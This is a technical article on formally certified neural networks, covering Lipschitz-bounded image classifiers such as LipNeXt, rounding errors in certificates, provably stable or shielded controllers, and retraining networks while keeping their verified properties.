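Certified training does not constrain the weights, so a verifier has to compute how sensitive each new version is to changes in its input. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the architecture limits this sensitivity whatever weights the network learns. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to image classifiers with two billion parameters.

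### From a gap in scores to a certified radius

A function is L-Lipschitz if it multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most L. Distance here means Euclidean (l2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The bounds of successive layers multiply, so a network built only from 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz.

Suppose such a network gives the top class a score that is M higher than the runner-up's. An altered image can change the answer only by closing this gap. The shortest way to do that is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2, which moves the list of scores by √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2. The network doesn't magnify distances, so the image must move at least as far. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the rule for any constant L:

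certified radius = M / (√2 · L)

For example, if L is 1 and the two highest scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the gap is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.21. This is larger than the field's usual test radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), which requires a gap of 0.2. A radius of 1 requires a gap of 1.41. The proof takes only the one forward pass that produces the answer.

A small Lipschitz constant is useful only if training also produces large gaps between the scores. Dividing all the scores of a 100-Lipschitz network by 100 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any answer, but it also divides every gap by 100. To produce large gaps, Hu and colleagues use a loss that raises the rival classes' scores before comparing them with the correct class's score.

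These radii aren't comparable with those for interval-trained networks, which limit the change to each pixel value separately. An l2 change of 36/255 can alter one value of a CIFAR-10 image by 36/255, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65/255 each.

### Training along the set of orthogonal matrices

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W magnifies distances by at most W's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. Multiplying the spectral norms of an ordinary network's layers gives a valid bound on how much the whole network magnifies distances, but the bound is usually far too large to certify anything useful. Orthogonal matrices (WᵀW = I) avoid this problem. They only rotate or reflect, so they preserve every distance and have a spectral norm of exactly 1.

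Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of keeping weights orthogonal. A penalty in the training loss pulls them towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. A parameterisation computes the weight matrix W from free parameters θ, for instance as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ just as e^w is positive for every w. This computation must be repeated throughout training. LipNeXt uses the third, manifold optimisation, in which the weights start out orthogonal and each update moves them along the set of orthogonal matrices.

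An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to W and so leaves this set. LipNeXt instead multiplies:

new W = W · exp(A)

The matrix A comes from the slope of the loss and is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions, A is determined by a single number t, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle t.

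Computing exp(A) exactly is slow for large matrices, but training steps are small, so Hu and colleagues usually approximate it with I + A + A²/2, adding one or two more terms for larger steps. In the two-dimensional case, the three-term formula stretches lengths by a factor of √(1 + t⁴/4). They use it only when A is small enough that a step stretches lengths by at most about two parts in ten million. Because these errors can build up over many steps, Hu and colleagues replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch, which resets all its singular values to 1.

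They also steady the training by regularly returning to earlier weights and moving only halfway towards the new ones. To do this, they add up the A matrices from the updates since then and apply half the total. If the earlier weights are no rotation and the new ones are a half turn, this gives a quarter turn. Averaging the two weight matrices would not work, since it would give the zero matrix. Leaving out either the halfway step or the end-of-epoch correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just under a percentage point.

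### Why convolutions become shifts

An image classifier also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Many networks use depthwise convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, over each channel separately. Hu and colleagues state that such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A kernel like this only shifts the channel and, if the weight is −1, flips the sign of its values.

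A kernel with two neighbouring weights, a and c, shows why. Given a row with one pixel of value 1 and the rest 0, it outputs a and c, so preserving length requires a² + c² = 1. Given a row with two neighbouring pixels of value 1 and the rest 0, it outputs a, a + c and c. The squared length of this output is 2 + 2ac, while that of the input is 2, so one of the weights must be 0. For longer kernels, the same argument works with two pixels as far apart as the kernel's first and last non-zero weights.

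The published proof differs from this one and has a gap. Its last step uses only two conditions, that the squared weights add up to 1 and that the weights add up to 1 or −1. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also meets both, and it preserves length on a row of three pixels whose ends are joined. The theorem therefore holds only if the kernel is small compared with the image, as it normally is. The gap doesn't affect the certificate, which relies only on shifts preserving distance.

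LipNeXt shifts a sixteenth of its channels by one pixel in each of four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before each shift, so different combinations shift in each block. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 85.0% with these shifts, 62.2% with no shifts and 79.0% with every channel shifted.

LipNeXt's non-linear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which never increases the distance between two inputs. It isn't clear how much restricting a network to such steps limits what it can compute. Brau and colleagues report that some 1-Lipschitz architectures can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but they know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which classifiers with many classes need.

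### Accuracy and size

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on ImageNet. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-bounded convolutional networks. LipNeXt was trained separately for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
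| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt certifies 8 points more than LiResNet. At 36/255, it leads BRONet by 3.6 points, but the lead falls to half a point if BRONet also trains on artificial images. LipNeXt did not use such images on ImageNet, so it might improve with them.

Ordinary networks are far more accurate. *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026) presents an unconstrained classifier that reaches 83.9% on ImageNet with 36.8 million parameters. The larger LipNeXt has about 54 times as many parameters and scores 27 points lower. Its clean accuracy is close to the 56.52% that *MAPS* (2026) lists for AlexNet, a network from 2012. These comparisons don't isolate how much the Lipschitz bound reduces accuracy, because the networks also differ in design and training.

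The loss of accuracy is much smaller on CIFAR-10. With generated training images, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified 81.7% of images at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. CNN7 reached 91.27% clean accuracy after ordinary training, but with about a thirtieth of the parameters and no extra images.

Hu and colleagues studied the effect of network size using 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. Width is the number of channels, and depth is the number of blocks.

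| Depth | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each doubling of the width added 3 to 4 points of certified accuracy, compared with a third of a point for the interval-trained network, but also quadrupled the number of parameters. Extra depth helped little beyond 32 blocks.

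More parameters can also lower certified accuracy when there is too little data. Without generated images, increasing the parameters from 64 to 256 million on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. According to Brau and colleagues, one study found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

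### What rounding does to the proof

The certificate is proved for exact real numbers and exactly orthogonal matrices, and small deviations can add up. Each LipNeXt block multiplies by three orthogonal matrices, so a network with 32 blocks performs 96 of these multiplications. If each matrix stretched lengths by 0.1%, the network's Lipschitz bound would rise by 10% and every certified radius would shrink by about 9%. A program that still used a Lipschitz constant of 1 would report radii that are too large.

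*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) documents errors of this kind in the program that certifies GloRo networks, an earlier Lipschitz-bounded design. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This hardly changes the network's true Lipschitz constant, but a bug made the program compute a far smaller one. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. It also estimated spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so it could underestimate the norms and inflate the certified radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that computes upper bounds in exact fractions, and they formally verified its code.

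Rounding in the network itself is a separate problem because it can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates from the verified program. For normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, he found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. In 16-bit arithmetic, he found them at radii up to about 0.009.

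Deliberately chosen weights are more dangerous. Murray added a huge bias to one layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the next, which greatly magnified the rounding errors. The program certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but a search found counterexamples for 24 of them. So the certificates are less trustworthy if whoever or whatever chooses the weights has an incentive to defeat the check.

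Murray subtracts a proved bound on the rounding error from the gap between scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, this lowered certified accuracy by only 0.1 points on MNIST, but from 35.95% to 27.52% on CIFAR-10. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than the one Murray tested. Murray's program handles only dense ReLU networks, so it can't be used to measure how much rounding affects LipNeXt's certificates. Developers could reduce the risk from rounding errors by running each finished version in higher precision and using a proved upper bound on its Lipschitz constant instead of assuming it is 1.

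### What a new version inherits

Apart from these numerical errors, a LipNeXt network stays in the verifiable class whenever it is retrained, so the rule for the radius remains valid. Recomputing certified accuracy takes one ordinary run over the test images, compared with about 131 hours for an MTL-IBP network. The network can also compute a certified radius for each new photograph it receives in use.

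However, an update can shrink the gaps between scores or change the answers, so certified accuracy may fall even if clean accuracy rises, as it did with the larger CIFAR-10 network. Limiting sensitivity to the input doesn't limit how much a weight update changes the output, so two 1-Lipschitz networks can give the same photograph different labels, each with a valid certificate.

The guarantee is also narrow. It covers small l2 changes to an image but not, for example, a rotation that moves many pixels at once. It shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct, so an image the network misclassifies with high confidence gets the same wrong answer throughout the certified radius. It does not prove specifications that cover a wide range of inputs, such as the one for ACAS Xu.

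### Why standard attention does not fit

Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention layers. An attention layer represents each token, such as a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers and replaces that list with a weighted average of the lists for all the tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so the input is effectively multiplied by itself, and no single constant limits the result.

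Three tokens, each a single number, are enough to show this. Suppose the tokens are 0, 10 and −10, and each token's weight is proportional to e raised to its product with the first token. Because the first token is 0, all three weights are equal and the weighted average is 0. Changing the first token to 0.1 moves the average to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the token. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, changing the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves the average to about 57.5, or 5,750 times the change. This factor grows without limit as the other two tokens move farther from 0.

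*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) avoids this by confining the tokens to a bounded region. Each layer subtracts a small multiple of the attention average from the token being updated, and the multiple shrinks with the square of the largest possible token size. This makes the layer 1-Lipschitz in that token when the others stay fixed. The layer's sensitivity to changes in the other tokens has a separate limit, which can be greater than 1. The paper proves that transformers built this way can approximate any single-output function with matching Lipschitz limits. The proof doesn't give the network size needed or show that training would find such a network.

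Trained language models have so far lost much of their accuracy under a small Lipschitz bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, scaled down the products in attention, removed the layers that normalise activations and capped the weights after every training step. They also made the shortcut connections take a weighted average of a block's input and output instead of the usual sum, which can double the bound at every layer.

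Their 145-million-parameter transformer, with a bound of 10, correctly predicted 21.2% of the next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to raise the bound to 10^264, which would make any certified radius too small to be meaningful. That bound is probably very loose, because the largest activation they observed in this network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues did better on a much smaller task, reaching 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2.

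For images, replacing attention has worked better than bounding it. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) replaced attention with shifts in a vision transformer and reported a certified accuracy of 63.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, with 71.8% clean accuracy. An earlier transformer with bounded attention had a clean accuracy of 75.1% but a certified accuracy of only 33.1%. Menon and colleagues estimated their Lipschitz constants by power iteration, so their certified figure may be too high. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

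## Controllers trained so that each policy can be proved safe or stable

Certificates for image classifiers cover small neighbourhoods of individual photographs. A controller, the program that steers a machine such as a drone, usually needs a specification for a whole region of states, because the machine may reach any of them. When the state is only a few numbers, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, a verifier can cut the region into boxes and check each one. This would be infeasible with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

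Researchers have kept successive controllers provably safe or stable in two ways. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train a network whose stability a verifier can prove quickly. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) leave the network unverified and use a simpler, verified controller as a backup.

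### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

At each time step, a controller reads the state x and chooses an action u(x). The dynamics, a known function f, then give the next state f(x, u(x)). Suppose the state is a single number that doubles at every step if left alone, and the controller should bring it to 0, the equilibrium. The controller can push by at most 1 in either direction. If it pushes by −1.2x, then

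next x = 2x − 1.2x = 0.8x

and the state shrinks by a fifth at each step. Beyond x = 0.83 the push is at its limit, and beyond x = 1 it is too weak to stop the state from growing.

A Lyapunov function V proves convergence without simulating any trajectories. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. The verifier only has to check a single step from every state, because a fall at each step keeps the system moving towards the equilibrium. CT-BaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, requires

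V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(state)

for every state in a chosen box where V is below a threshold ρ. The next state must also stay inside the box. The constant κ is positive and sets the speed of convergence. The states with V below ρ then form a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system always converges to the equilibrium.

In the example, with V = |x| and κ = 0.1, the condition holds up to |x| = 0.909. If retraining changes the push to −0.9x, the next state is 1.1x, so the state moves away from the equilibrium and the new version has no region of attraction.

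### Splitting hard regions during training

Earlier researchers mostly used counterexample-guided training. They used a program to search for states that violated the condition, trained the controller and V on those states, and repeated this until the search found no more. A verifier then checked the whole region. This step can be slow because the verifier works with bounds, and training on individual states doesn't tighten them.

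In the example, on the box from x = 0.4 to 0.5, interval arithmetic pairs the largest value of 2x, which is 1, with the weakest push, −0.48. This gives an upper bound of 0.52 on the next state, but the condition allows at most 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the proof fails even though the condition is true. The proof succeeds on the narrower box from 0.4 to 0.42. If the controller pushed by −1.5x instead, the proof would succeed on a box four times as wide, from 0.4 to 0.48. Training on the bound favors −1.5x, whereas counterexample-guided training does not, because neither controller violates the condition.

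CT-BaB computes a certified upper bound on the violation in each box and minimises these bounds. It uses CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with linear bounds. Linear bounds would cancel most of the error in the example, but they can only approximate the sines and products in real dynamics. The loss also includes a small term for the worst states that an attack finds, and another that encourages a large region of attraction. Without the second term, training could satisfy the condition by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, so that the condition applied to hardly any states.

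CT-BaB starts with a coarse grid of boxes and splits them during training, because a single bound over the whole region would be far too loose and a uniform fine grid would waste computation on the easy parts. After each epoch, it halves every box it could not verify, cutting along whichever dimension gives the lowest loss. For the largest system tested, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to 20.4 million, and 94% of them were verified by the end of training. α,β-CROWN then split the remaining boxes further until it had proved the condition everywhere.

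α,β-CROWN normally starts over from the undivided region. Shi and colleagues modified it to load the boxes from training, which cut the final check of the largest system from over 12 hours to 0.8 hours. Because the verifier still computes new bounds for every box, a developer could also load old boxes when checking an updated controller. Poorly chosen boxes would slow the check but not make it unsound. Shi and colleagues did not test reusing boxes for an updated controller.

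### Results against counterexample-guided training

The table compares CT-BaB with the earlier counterexample-guided methods. Each entry gives the time for the final check and the certified region of attraction as a share of the box of states under study. The cart-pole comparison uses a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues, and the others use a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues. In the last row, the drone must estimate its state from distance readings, and the estimation errors count as extra dimensions.

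| System | Dimensions | Counterexample-guided | CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s, 42% | 1.8 s, 88% |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 39 s, 51% | 3.0 s, 58% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2.2 min, 0.2% | 2.7 s, 8.4% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 h, 0.06% | 49 s, 1.0% |
| The same, with estimated state | 8 | 8.9 h, 0.0007% | 0.8 h, 0.1% |

The certified shares look tiny in the larger systems partly because a region narrower than the box fills a smaller fraction of it as dimensions are added. A region half as wide as the box in each of eight dimensions fills only 0.4% of it. The 164-fold gain in volume in the last row corresponds to a region about 1.9 times as wide in each dimension.

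The networks are also tiny. The controller for the drone, which has a six-dimensional state, has one hidden layer of eight ReLUs and 74 weights and biases in total. Its Lyapunov function is a quadratic function, not a network. The pendulum and path-tracking controllers each have three hidden layers of eight neurons, and their Lyapunov functions are networks with hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons.

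CT-BaB made verification faster but training slower. For the six-dimensional drone, it trained for 1.5 hours, compared with 8 minutes for counterexample-guided training, and took longer in total (1.51 hours against 1.24). For the eight-dimensional system, it took less time in total (2.8 hours against 9.0).

The advantage is also less consistent than the table suggests. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reran both methods with five random seeds each. For path tracking with strong steering, CT-BaB succeeded in three of five runs, and its regions had an average area of 15.3. Yang and colleagues' method succeeded in all five, with an average area of 24.1. On the cart-pole, CT-BaB succeeded in only one of five. A developer who retrains with CT-BaB must therefore expect some new versions to fail, and needs to keep the last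 certified one in service.

### Building more of the proof into training

A suitable formula for V can remove part of the check. CT-BaB's Lyapunov functions are zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, so the verifier only has to check that V falls and that the state stays in the box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, get the same guarantee from

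V(x) = ½ · ‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

where G is a network that cannot shrink any distance by more than a fixed factor. Its design combines orthogonal layers, like those in LipNeXt, with layers that have built-in upper and lower limits on how much they stretch distances. V can therefore be zero only at x = 0. They still have to verify the fall in V, and they leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where the fall becomes too small to check numerically. Their proof therefore does not establish that the state converges all the way to the equilibrium.

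For safety, training can even produce the whole proof. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains a barrier certificate, a function that is positive on every unsafe state and zero or negative on every starting state. The function must decrease along trajectories wherever it equals zero, so no trajectory can cross from the starting states to the unsafe ones. The training loss uses sound bounds over entire sets of states, so a loss of zero proves safety without a separate verification step. The certificate applies to one fixed system, so a new controller would need a new certificate.

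### Learning behind a verified shield

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, by trial and error. Every intermediate policy acts on the environment, so each one must be safe, including the poor ones early in training. Anderson and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify a neural network repeatedly during learning. The best verifiers in 2020 could not verify any network from the team's benchmarks within half an hour.

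Their system, REVEL, therefore combines a neural policy f with a simple policy g, called the shield. A verifier proves the shield safe by finding an invariant, a set of states φ that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and which the shield never leaves. The proof relies on a worst-case model that lists every state that could follow an action. At each step, the combined policy applies this rule:

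if every possible next state after f's action lies in φ, take f's action; otherwise, take g's action

Suppose a robot is 3 metres from a wall and each move can be off by 0.1 metres. The shield moves the robot slowly away from the wall, and φ contains all distances of at least 1 metre. If the network proposes moving 1.5 metres towards the wall, the robot ends up at least 1.4 metres from it, so the rule allows the move. A move of 2 metres could bring the robot to 0.9 metres, so the shield acts instead. The robot stays in φ whatever the network proposes, so the proof still holds after any change to the network's weights.

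A fixed shield can be needlessly strict, though. With a shield whose invariant extended to 0.5 metres, the robot could have made the second move. REVEL therefore updates the shield in a loop:

1. Lift: train a network to imitate the current shield, and combine the two under the rule above.
2. Update: improve the network by ordinary gradient steps. The shield and its proof stay the same.
3. Project: search for a new shield that behaves as much like the improved combined policy as possible.
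4. Verify: compute an invariant for the new shield, and start again.

The shields are piecewise linear: flat cuts divide the states into regions, each with its own linear rule. To project, REVEL cuts a region in two, fits a new linear rule to each part, and keeps the result if it imitates the combined policy better. To keep each rule safe during fitting, REVEL finds a box around the rule's current weights in which abstract interpretation proves every rule safe. It then takes a gradient step, moves the weights back into the box if they have left it, and computes a new box. As in the toy network with w between 1.2 and 3, one proof covers many versions, but here the certified range is recomputed after each step.

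### The error that projection introduces

A piecewise linear shield can only approximate what the network has learned. If the network's action is x² for x between 0 and 1, the best single line is off by up to 1/8, and the best two lines, one for each half of the interval, are off by up to 1/32. More pieces reduce the error but take longer to fit and verify.

Anderson and colleagues prove a limit on how much this matters. Over T rounds, the average cost of the shields exceeds the cost of the best possible shield by an amount of the order of

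σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ

where ε is the projection error, σ and β are the noise and bias in the estimated gradients, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and ζ is the probability that the shield has to step in. More rounds shrink 1/T but not ε, so an inexact projection leaves a lasting error. Frequent interventions also hurt, because the network learns nothing from actions it did not choose.

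The theorem assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is not true of many real tasks. The experiments used only five new shields per run. The theorem also compares REVEL's shields with the best shield, not with the best network, so it doesn't measure how much the restriction to piecewise linear shields reduces performance. REVEL's final policy can outperform its own shield, because the network acts whenever the rule permits.

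### Safety violations, reward and computing time

The ten benchmarks include driving under a speed limit, steering round obstacles, swinging up a pendulum and following another car. Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two learning methods that have no worst-case guarantee. One was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected number of violations below a limit. The other was deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a standard method, with an added penalty for violations.

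CPO and DDPG each violated the safety specification on eight of the ten benchmarks. CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run on the pendulum and 673 on the car-following task. DDPG averaged 4,956 on a racing task. REVEL's proofs rule out such violations as long as the worst-case model is correct.

REVEL achieved this safety with little loss of reward. It did better than CPO on four benchmarks and slightly worse on two, and it matched or beat DDPG on seven. Anderson and colleagues also ran REVEL with a fixed shield to represent earlier methods of verified exploration. Updating the shield gave better results on four benchmarks, by a wide margin on two of them. In the car-following task, the fixed shield made the car slow down early, while the updated shield let it close the gap faster and brake later without crashing. The policies trained with CPO and DDPG ran into the car in front.

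REVEL's main drawback was computing time. On eight of the benchmarks, computing the shields took an average of 87% of its time. In one driving task, updating the network took 16 minutes and computing the five shields took about 7 hours. The other two benchmarks had simpler specifications, and computing the shields took less than two minutes for each.

Requiring proofs therefore reduced performance much less here than in image classification. REVEL doesn't restrict its network's weights, and a good driver would avoid crashes anyway, so the specification seldom conflicts with the goal. The results for CT-BaB are weaker evidence of this, because they compare two kinds of provable controller and don't show how large a region an unrestricted controller could stabilise.

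### Limits on the number of dimensions

Splitting a region into boxes becomes impractical as dimensions are added. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) shows that the worst-case number of boxes is proportional to (1/δ)^n with simple Lipschitz bounds, where δ is the precision of the check and n is the number of dimensions. Halving δ multiplies this number by 4 in two dimensions and by 256 in eight. Bounds that also use the function's slope and curvature halve the exponent, so the factor in eight dimensions falls from 256 to 16.

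The measured time to check that V falls also rose steeply, from 0.7 seconds for a two-dimensional pendulum to 13 seconds for a four-dimensional cart-pole, 8 minutes for a six-dimensional drone and 9.5 hours for an eight-dimensional robot arm. The systems differ in other ways too, so the number of dimensions may not explain the whole increase.

Counterexample-guided training with exact verification reaches six to twelve dimensions, according to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026). Beyond that, researchers mostly rely on weaker evidence. Li and colleagues trained controllers with far larger regions of attraction than CT-BaB's, but could prove convergence only for systems with up to four dimensions. The proof for the cart-pole took 21 hours. For their six-dimensional systems, they relied on an attack that found no violations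 of the Lyapunov condition. For a twelve-dimensional drone, a longer search often still found violations, although more than a million simulated flights all converged. *SCORE* (2026) reaches 500 dimensions on a linear test system, but its certificate is statistical rather than a proof.

### Model error and the written specification

A proof about a controller depends on the model of its surroundings. In the example, suppose the state really grows by a factor of 2.3 at each step instead of 2. A push of −1.2x then gives a next state of 1.1x, and the system moves away from the equilibrium even though the proof is valid for the model. A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition that uses controllers trained with CT-BaB has the same limitation. Ladner and colleagues report that a small ReLU network approximates the drone's dynamics, so a proof applies to that network and carries over to a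 real drone only if the approximation is good enough.

A developer who knows a limit on the model's error can include it in the proof. If the growth factor is known to lie between 1.9 and 2.1, the example controller still passes, but only for |x| up to 0.83 instead of 0.909. Wei and colleagues do this for real systems by treating model error as a disturbance of limited size. They stress that the guarantee is only as strong as the error limit, which must be established separately. REVEL's worst-case models also allow for uncertainty, but Anderson and colleagues built them by hand for each benchmark and kept them fixed during learning. If the environment changes so that an outcome falls outside the model, the shield's proof no longer applies.

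Finally, someone has to write down what the controller must do. For stability, this takes little more than naming the equilibrium, but the resulting proof doesn't rule out hitting an obstacle on the way there unless the specification does. REVEL needs an explicit set of unsafe states, and its experiments proved safety only for a fixed number of steps. Anderson and colleagues warn that correct specifications are hard to write and that inexperienced users may trust a proof of the wrong one. For a car, "do not hit the vehicle in front" can be written as a condition on distance. Many of the things people want from a language model have no comparable formula, so we can't yet apply either method to them.

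## Retraining a verified network without losing its certificates

CT-BaB's controllers are small enough to verify again after every retraining. For larger networks, developers would rather keep the existing proof. Liu and colleagues argue that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is that it loses its certification, not the computing time.

Retraining often breaks a proof because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites weights that the old task depends on. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, use the old certificates to guide retraining, then check them and repair any that broke. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, certify a region of weights before retraining and keep every later version inside it.

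### Steering with the old certificates

For each specification they have proved, Pham and Sun store a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. The bounds come from DeepPoly, a fast incomplete verifier. They form a valid certificate if values within one layer's bounds always produce values within the next layer's bounds, and the last layer's bounds imply the specification. After an update, a program can check each layer separately, without splitting the problem into cases.

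Before retraining, the method samples a few inputs from the region that each certificate covers, labels them with the old network and adds them to the new training data. During training, it applies a penalty whenever an input from a certified region gives a neuron a value outside its stored bounds. The penalty is the squared distance between that value and the middle of the interval. With bounds of 2 and 4, a value of 5 gets a penalty of (5 − 3)² = 4, and a value of 3.5 gets none.

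Neither step guarantees that the certificates remain valid, so the method checks them after every epoch. If one no longer holds, the verifier first tries to prove the specification from scratch. If that fails, a clipping step changes biases to bring neurons' values back within their stored bounds. Suppose a neuron's bounds are 0 and 2, and the sum of its weighted inputs, before adding the bias, now ranges from 1 to 2.5. Any bias between −1 and −0.5 works, and clipping picks the middle, −0.75. If the sum ranged from 1 to 4, no bias would work, because that range is wider than the stored bounds and a bias can only shift it.

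Pham and Sun retrained an ACAS Xu network, which recommends whichever of five advisories has the highest score. The specification forbids "no conflict" on a certain box of inputs. Before retraining, the stored bounds kept the score for "no conflict" below 1.76 and the score for a weak right turn above 2.04, which proves that the network met the specification. The retraining used inputs from another region, where "no conflict" is the required answer. This broke the specification, and clipping failed at first because the stored bounds required the bias for "no conflict" to be both at least −0.13 and at most −1.14.

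The stored bounds were stricter than the proof required. The proof needs only an upper bound on "no conflict" and a lower bound on the right turn, so the lower bound on "no conflict" and the upper bound on the right turn can be loosened. Pham and Sun find looser bounds with Craig interpolation, a method from logic that looks for a weaker statement that still implies the specification. They lowered the lower bound on "no conflict" from −3.35 to −6.70 and doubled the upper bound on the right turn. The bias for "no conflict" could then lie anywhere between −3.48 and −1.14, and clipping made the network meet the specification again. The repair lowered the network's accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. Loosening the bounds further than necessary lowered it much more.

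### What the certificates preserved

Pham and Sun tested 42 ACAS Xu networks and one network each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Census. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks first learned five classes and then the other five. The Census network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and its specifications require the prediction to stay the same if only the person's gender changes. Each table entry gives the number of specifications that still held after retraining, followed by accuracy. "Old data" means that retraining also used 20% of the original training data.

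| Dataset | Neurons, including inputs | Ordinary | Certified | Ordinary, old data | Certified, old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 310 | 37 of 42, 89.3% | 42 of 42, 89.4% | 42 of 42, 90.8% | 42 of 42, 90.7% |
| MNIST | 864 → 944 | 0 of 25, 46.9% | 25 of 25, 74.7% | 23 of 25, 93.0% | 25 of 25, 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,827 → 4,582 | 0 of 25, 37.0% | 25 of 25, 33.0% | 4 of 25, 46.8% | 25 of 25, 39.8% |
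| Census | 139 | 10 of 10, 81.9% | 10 of 10, 82.6% | 10 of 10, 84.1% | 10 of 10, 84.1% |

The method kept all 102 specifications and added only half a minute to the seven and a half minutes of training on CIFAR-10. But the sampled data alone was enough to keep 101 of them, and only one of the 45 networks needed clipping, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often clipping would succeed on harder updates. Any certificate that passes the check is valid, but the method doesn't guarantee that every certificate will pass.

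The networks and the certified regions are also small. Most of the neurons in the table are input values, and the MNIST network has 75 hidden neurons before retraining and 150 after. The MNIST perturbation radius is 0.01, a tenth of the smallest MNIST radius that Xiao and colleagues used. The CIFAR-10 radius is 0.001, about an eighth of 2/255.

On these two datasets, the retrained network has extra neurons for the new classes. The new neurons take input from the old ones but don't feed back into them, so they can't push the old neurons' values outside their stored bounds. But a new class could still outscore an old one, and the stored bounds don't cover the new outputs, so a verifier has to prove robustness again over all ten classes.

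Keeping the certificates lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 points when old data is available, and the loss grows with repeated retraining. In another experiment, Pham and Sun taught networks two classes at a time and retrained them four times. All 25 certificates survived every round, but final accuracy without old data was only 34.2% on MNIST and 18.2% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. With old data, the certified CIFAR-10 network reached 33.8%. Ordinary retraining with old data reached 45.8% but kept only 8 of the 25 specifications.

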